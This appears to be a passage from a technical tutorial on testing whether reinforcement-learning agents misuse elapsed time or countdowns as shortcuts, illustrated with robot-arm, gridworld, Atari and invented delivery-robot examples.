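Reliance on time is worth testing even in tasks without a deadline, because a policy can use elapsed time as a proxy for progress. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies simulated robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. In one task, the robot must pick up a cube and put it down a requested number of times, then press a button. The demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy. If an operator pauses the robot for a few seconds, elapsed time no longer reliably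 predicts that number.

The answer to the first question, together with what the agent can see, determines the basic treatment.

| | Clock visible to the agent | Clock hidden from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Real deadline** | Keep the clock as remaining time, record the limit as a termination, and train on every limit the agent will face | Add the remaining time (elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes) and record the limit as a termination |
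| **Artificial deadline** | Remove or randomise the clock, record the limit as a truncation, and bootstrap from the last state | Leave the clock hidden, record the limit as a truncation, and bootstrap from the last state |

In April 2023, RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training scripts and tuned settings, made the change in the lower left cell. It removed the time feature from its Panda and Fetch robot-arm tasks because a new replay buffer was supposed to handle timeouts correctly.

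### Freezing and shifting the clock

All the tests use the following example, whose numbers are invented. A delivery robot trains in 300-step episodes. It earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses a little reward for each step it drives, and every delivery takes 40 steps. Its input includes a countdown that falls from 1 to 0. After training, it delivers seven parcels by step 280 and then parks, because 20 steps are too few for an eighth. In deployment it will work all day, so the deadline is artificial.

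The simplest test is to hold the agent's time input constant while the episode runs. sb3-contrib, a package of additions to the Stable-Baselines3 library, includes a tool that adds the remaining time to an agent's input as $1 - t/T$ and has a test mode that fixes this value. According to sb3-contrib's *Gym Wrappers*, this allows a check that the agent hasn't learned "a deterministic pre-defined sequence of actions". *Gym Wrappers* gives the constant as zero, which would mean that no time is left, but the code in *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* sets it to 1, which means that the whole episode remains.

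With the countdown stuck at 1, the delivery robot still delivers seven parcels in 300 steps and sets off with an eighth, so it isn't using the countdown to choose its route. With the countdown stuck at 0, it parks immediately and delivers nothing, so the countdown does control when it stops. A tester should therefore freeze the countdown at several values. If the building's doors really locked at step 300, neither result would be a fault.

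Shifting the clock or changing its speed gives a more specific test, because an agent that relies on the clock should err in a predictable direction. Zhang and An multiplied the time stamps in the robot's memory by a constant and left the images unchanged. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, successes fell from 47 to 18 out of 50, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When it ran at half speed, the robot performed extra repetitions. Confusion at an unfamiliar input wouldn't explain why the errors changed direction with the clock.

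The same response can be correct in another task. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar test on trained robot policies whose tasks depend on how long ago a cue appeared. Halving the time intervals given to the policies made them release a button and enter a passage later, and doubling the intervals made them act earlier. A policy that ignored the change would not have learned the task's timing.

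If the delivery robot's countdown reads 100 steps too low, the robot makes five deliveries by step 200 and then parks for the remaining 100 steps. If the deadline is real, this shows that the robot responds to the clock as it should and that the clock needs to be accurate.

### Hiding the clock

Hiding an on-screen clock can disturb an agent for reasons unrelated to time. Atrey and colleagues distinguish "distortion" interventions, which change the pixels but not the game state, from "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change other relevant things. A black rectangle over a timer is a distortion, and the network may react to the strange image instead of the missing information. Covering an irrelevant area of the same size gives a baseline. Resetting the game's internal timer avoids strange images but could also move enemies that follow the same timer.

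A recurrent agent can also keep time by itself. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid while seeing only the area in front of them. Episodes stopped after 32 steps, and the reward for success at step $t$ was $1 - 0.9t/32$. The recurrent agent did much better than a network without memory, which looked like evidence that it remembered the map. Reveron-Fonseca then gave the time step to agents without usable memory. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes on 64 new maps, averaged over 10 or 20 training runs.

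| Agent | Time step hidden | Time step visible |
|---|---|---|
| Small network without memory | 61.9 | 90.7 |
| Larger network without memory | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| Recurrent network, memory erased at every step | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| Recurrent network | 95.0 | not tested |

Most of the apparent benefit of memory was thus available from the time step alone. A linear model could predict the time step from the recurrent network's internal state, explaining 84% of its variance, but could not predict it from the observation. Training produced only part of this, since the figure was already 52% beforehand. Reveron-Fonseca attributes the clock's benefit to better value estimates, since the reward falls with time. But the networks also used the time step to choose actions, so it may have helped them vary their search as the episode went on. The experiment covers one small task and doesn't separate these explanations.

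The recurrent agent in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), which was trained specifically to measure time, still produced the right intervals when the experimenters replaced its video with blank or constant frames. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), even a network without explicit memory learned to reproduce intervals, though more slowly and less accurately than a recurrent one.

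Suppose the designer retrains the delivery robot with a recurrent network and no countdown, but the software still records each cutoff as a termination. The new robot also parks at step 280, because it has learned to count steps. Correcting the learning target so that cutoffs are no longer treated as terminations removes the incentive to park.

### Changing the limit and running past it

Testing with a new limit shows whether the agent uses the remaining time or has memorised one episode length. The delivery robot has learned to start a delivery only when the countdown reads at least $40/300$, or 0.133. If the limit becomes 600 steps and the countdown is rescaled to run from 1 to 0 over them, that reading corresponds to 80 steps. The robot then parks at step 560, although it has exactly enough time for a fifteenth delivery. With a limit of 150 steps, the same reading corresponds to 20 steps,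 so the robot sets off on a fourth delivery with 30 steps left and runs out of time. If the real deadline varies, the countdown would therefore need the common scale described earlier.

If a deadline is artificial, the most direct test is to let the run continue past it. Over 3,000 steps, a robot that never stopped would make 75 deliveries, while the original robot makes seven and then stays parked with its countdown at zero. The time-aware Hopper would also fail, by falling after its final leap. If the deadline is real, the test is irrelevant to deployment because nothing the agent does after the deadline counts.

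Any test that changes the time limit must separate the effect of a better policy from the effect of a longer episode, because total scores usually rise with the time allowed even if the agent plays no better. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that researchers had compared Atari scores from games capped at five minutes with scores from games capped at 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so the longer cap gives about six times the score.

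A time limit can also make good agents impossible to rank. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, three strong algorithms had almost identical published scores because all three reached the 30-minute limit. As agents improve, more games stop being useful for comparing them.

Toromanoff and colleagues evaluated Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under three time limits. On their scale, a random player scores 0% and the human world record is 100%.

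| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN led under every limit, but capping episodes hid large differences in individual games. With no limit, Rainbow-IQN could play Asteroids indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow could in none. The means without a limit need careful interpretation because an agent that never loses has no final score, so Toromanoff and colleagues assigned such games 200% of the world record.

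They recommend removing the cap, which in practice means setting it to 100 hours, and ending a game only after five minutes without reward. Some limit is necessary because an emulator bug can freeze a game forever. A tester who has to keep a cap would also benefit from comparing reward per step and reporting how many runs reach the limit.

### Interrupting the agent

The last intervention disturbs the agent rather than the clock, so that its step count no longer matches its position. SMACv2's random starts and Atari's sticky actions do this to agents that follow memorised sequences. If a person blocks the delivery robot for 60 steps during its third trip, a robot that reacts to what it sees carries on and finishes six deliveries. A robot that follows a fixed list of actions turns at the step when it would usually reach the end of the corridor, and hits a wall.

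An agent can pass that test and still misjudge its progress. Zhang and An's robots didn't follow a fixed list, and they handled the cube normally after an interruption. But when the experimenters paused the robot twice for five seconds, successes on the counting task fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and on a second counting task from 44 to 10. In nearly all the failures, the robot stopped early, as though each pause had been a completed repetition.

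A control experiment tested whether the interruption itself had lowered the success rate. It repeated the pauses but kept the paused frames out of the robot's memory and stopped the time stamps from advancing. Success returned to within three episodes of its original level. This comparison is useful for any agent with memory because both conditions have the same physical disturbance. Small differences should be interpreted cautiously, though, because two runs of the same condition differed by 8 episodes out of 50.

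Removing the time stamps didn't solve the problem, as a robot trained without them succeeded in only 21 and 14 out of 50 episodes with pauses. Its memory held 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, so some frames still came from the pause, and the robot treated them as evidence of work done. Adding pauses to the training data didn't solve the problem either, and it made the robot worse at counting when nothing interrupted it.

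Changing which frames entered the memory helped. When the world returned to an earlier state, Zhang and An collapsed the stretch in between into a single frame. This at least doubled the number of successes when the robot paused, rolled its wrist back and forth or grasped at empty air, but it recovered little of the performance lost to brief stops at random times. The method relied on signals from the simulator and can treat a genuine repetition as a pause. It would also be wrong for tasks where the robot has to wait for a set time.

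### Comparing two value estimates

Some tests for hidden time need no intervention. In the earlier one-state example, where the agent couldn't see the clock, one-step bootstrapping settled at a value of 50.3 and complete returns at 37.2. With the remaining time in the input, both methods would find the true value for every step. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of gap into a general measure of partial observability.

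They use a family of learning targets that runs from one method to the other:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the target is the one-step target, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the complete return. The *lambda discrepancy* is the typical difference between the values that two settings of $\lambda$ converge to:

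$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\right)^2\right]}$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $a$ is its action, and the average follows how often the agent encounters each pair. In the one-state example, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives an estimate of 46.0. The gap between 0 and 0.95 is therefore only 4 points, against 13 points between 0 and 1, so the two settings should be far apart.

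Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is always zero if the observations have the Markov property, and that if any policy produces a non-zero discrepancy in an environment, almost every policy does. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that always waits in state A receives no rewards, so both estimates are zero and the discrepancy is zero despite the hidden clock. A policy that sometimes jumps produces a non-zero discrepancy. A tester who finds no discrepancy should therefore try again with slightly more random actions.

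The discrepancy can correctly be zero even when the agent lacks some information. If each step of the one-state example had a 1% chance of ending the episode, both methods would give 50.3, and a clock would be useless. But the discrepancy can also be zero when the agent needs memory. In an environment called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then choose a direction according to whether they match. It needs to remember the colours, yet every observation has an expected return of zero, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues found that adding a small, randomly chosen memory usually makes the discrepancy nonzero.

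The measure has three other limits as a test for hidden time:

- The proofs apply only to values that have converged. With a fixed step size, the bootstrapped estimate in the one-state example swings by about 5 points in every episode, enough to hide a 4-point gap.
- A gap means that the agent's input is missing something, which may not be the time. The tester should add the remaining time and see whether the gap closes.
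- With an artificial deadline, complete returns must include the estimated value of the last state. Otherwise the tester would compare 100 with 37.2 and find a gap that comes from the cutoff itself.

Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy in training. They gave a recurrent agent two value networks and penalised the difference between them. On four large tasks with hidden information, this agent learned faster and scored higher than the ordinary recurrent agent.

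### Cases the procedure does not settle

Elapsed time can be a legitimate cue even when the exact deadline is unknown. Suppose the delivery robot's doors lock at some point between steps 200 and 400, with every step equally likely, and that the penalty for losing a parcel equals the reward for delivering one. A delivery that starts at step 200 has an 80% chance of finishing in time. If the doors are still open at step 320, the chance is about 50%, so the robot gains nothing on average by setting off. If doors that are still open had the same chance of locking at every step, elapsed time would not help, as with the random endings described earlier. The right treatment depends on the distribution of closing times, and if the designer doesn't know it, testing the robot won't reveal it.

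In a very long deployment, the deadline may matter only near the end. If the doors lock after 28,800 steps, the robot should ignore the time for nearly the whole day and then avoid starting a delivery it can't finish. The designer could show it a countdown that stays at 300 until the last 300 steps. Some training episodes would hold the countdown at 300 and bootstrap at the cutoff, while others would count down to a termination.

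Legitimacy is hardest to judge when time is an imperfect substitute for something the agent can't observe. A robot that can't count its repetitions might do best to rely on elapsed time if operators rarely pause it. The clock would then be a legitimate cue by definition, because the best policy for that robot uses it, but the same policy would fail at every pause. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often pauses happen and how serious each failure is. Zhang and An didn't measure how often pauses happen in real use.
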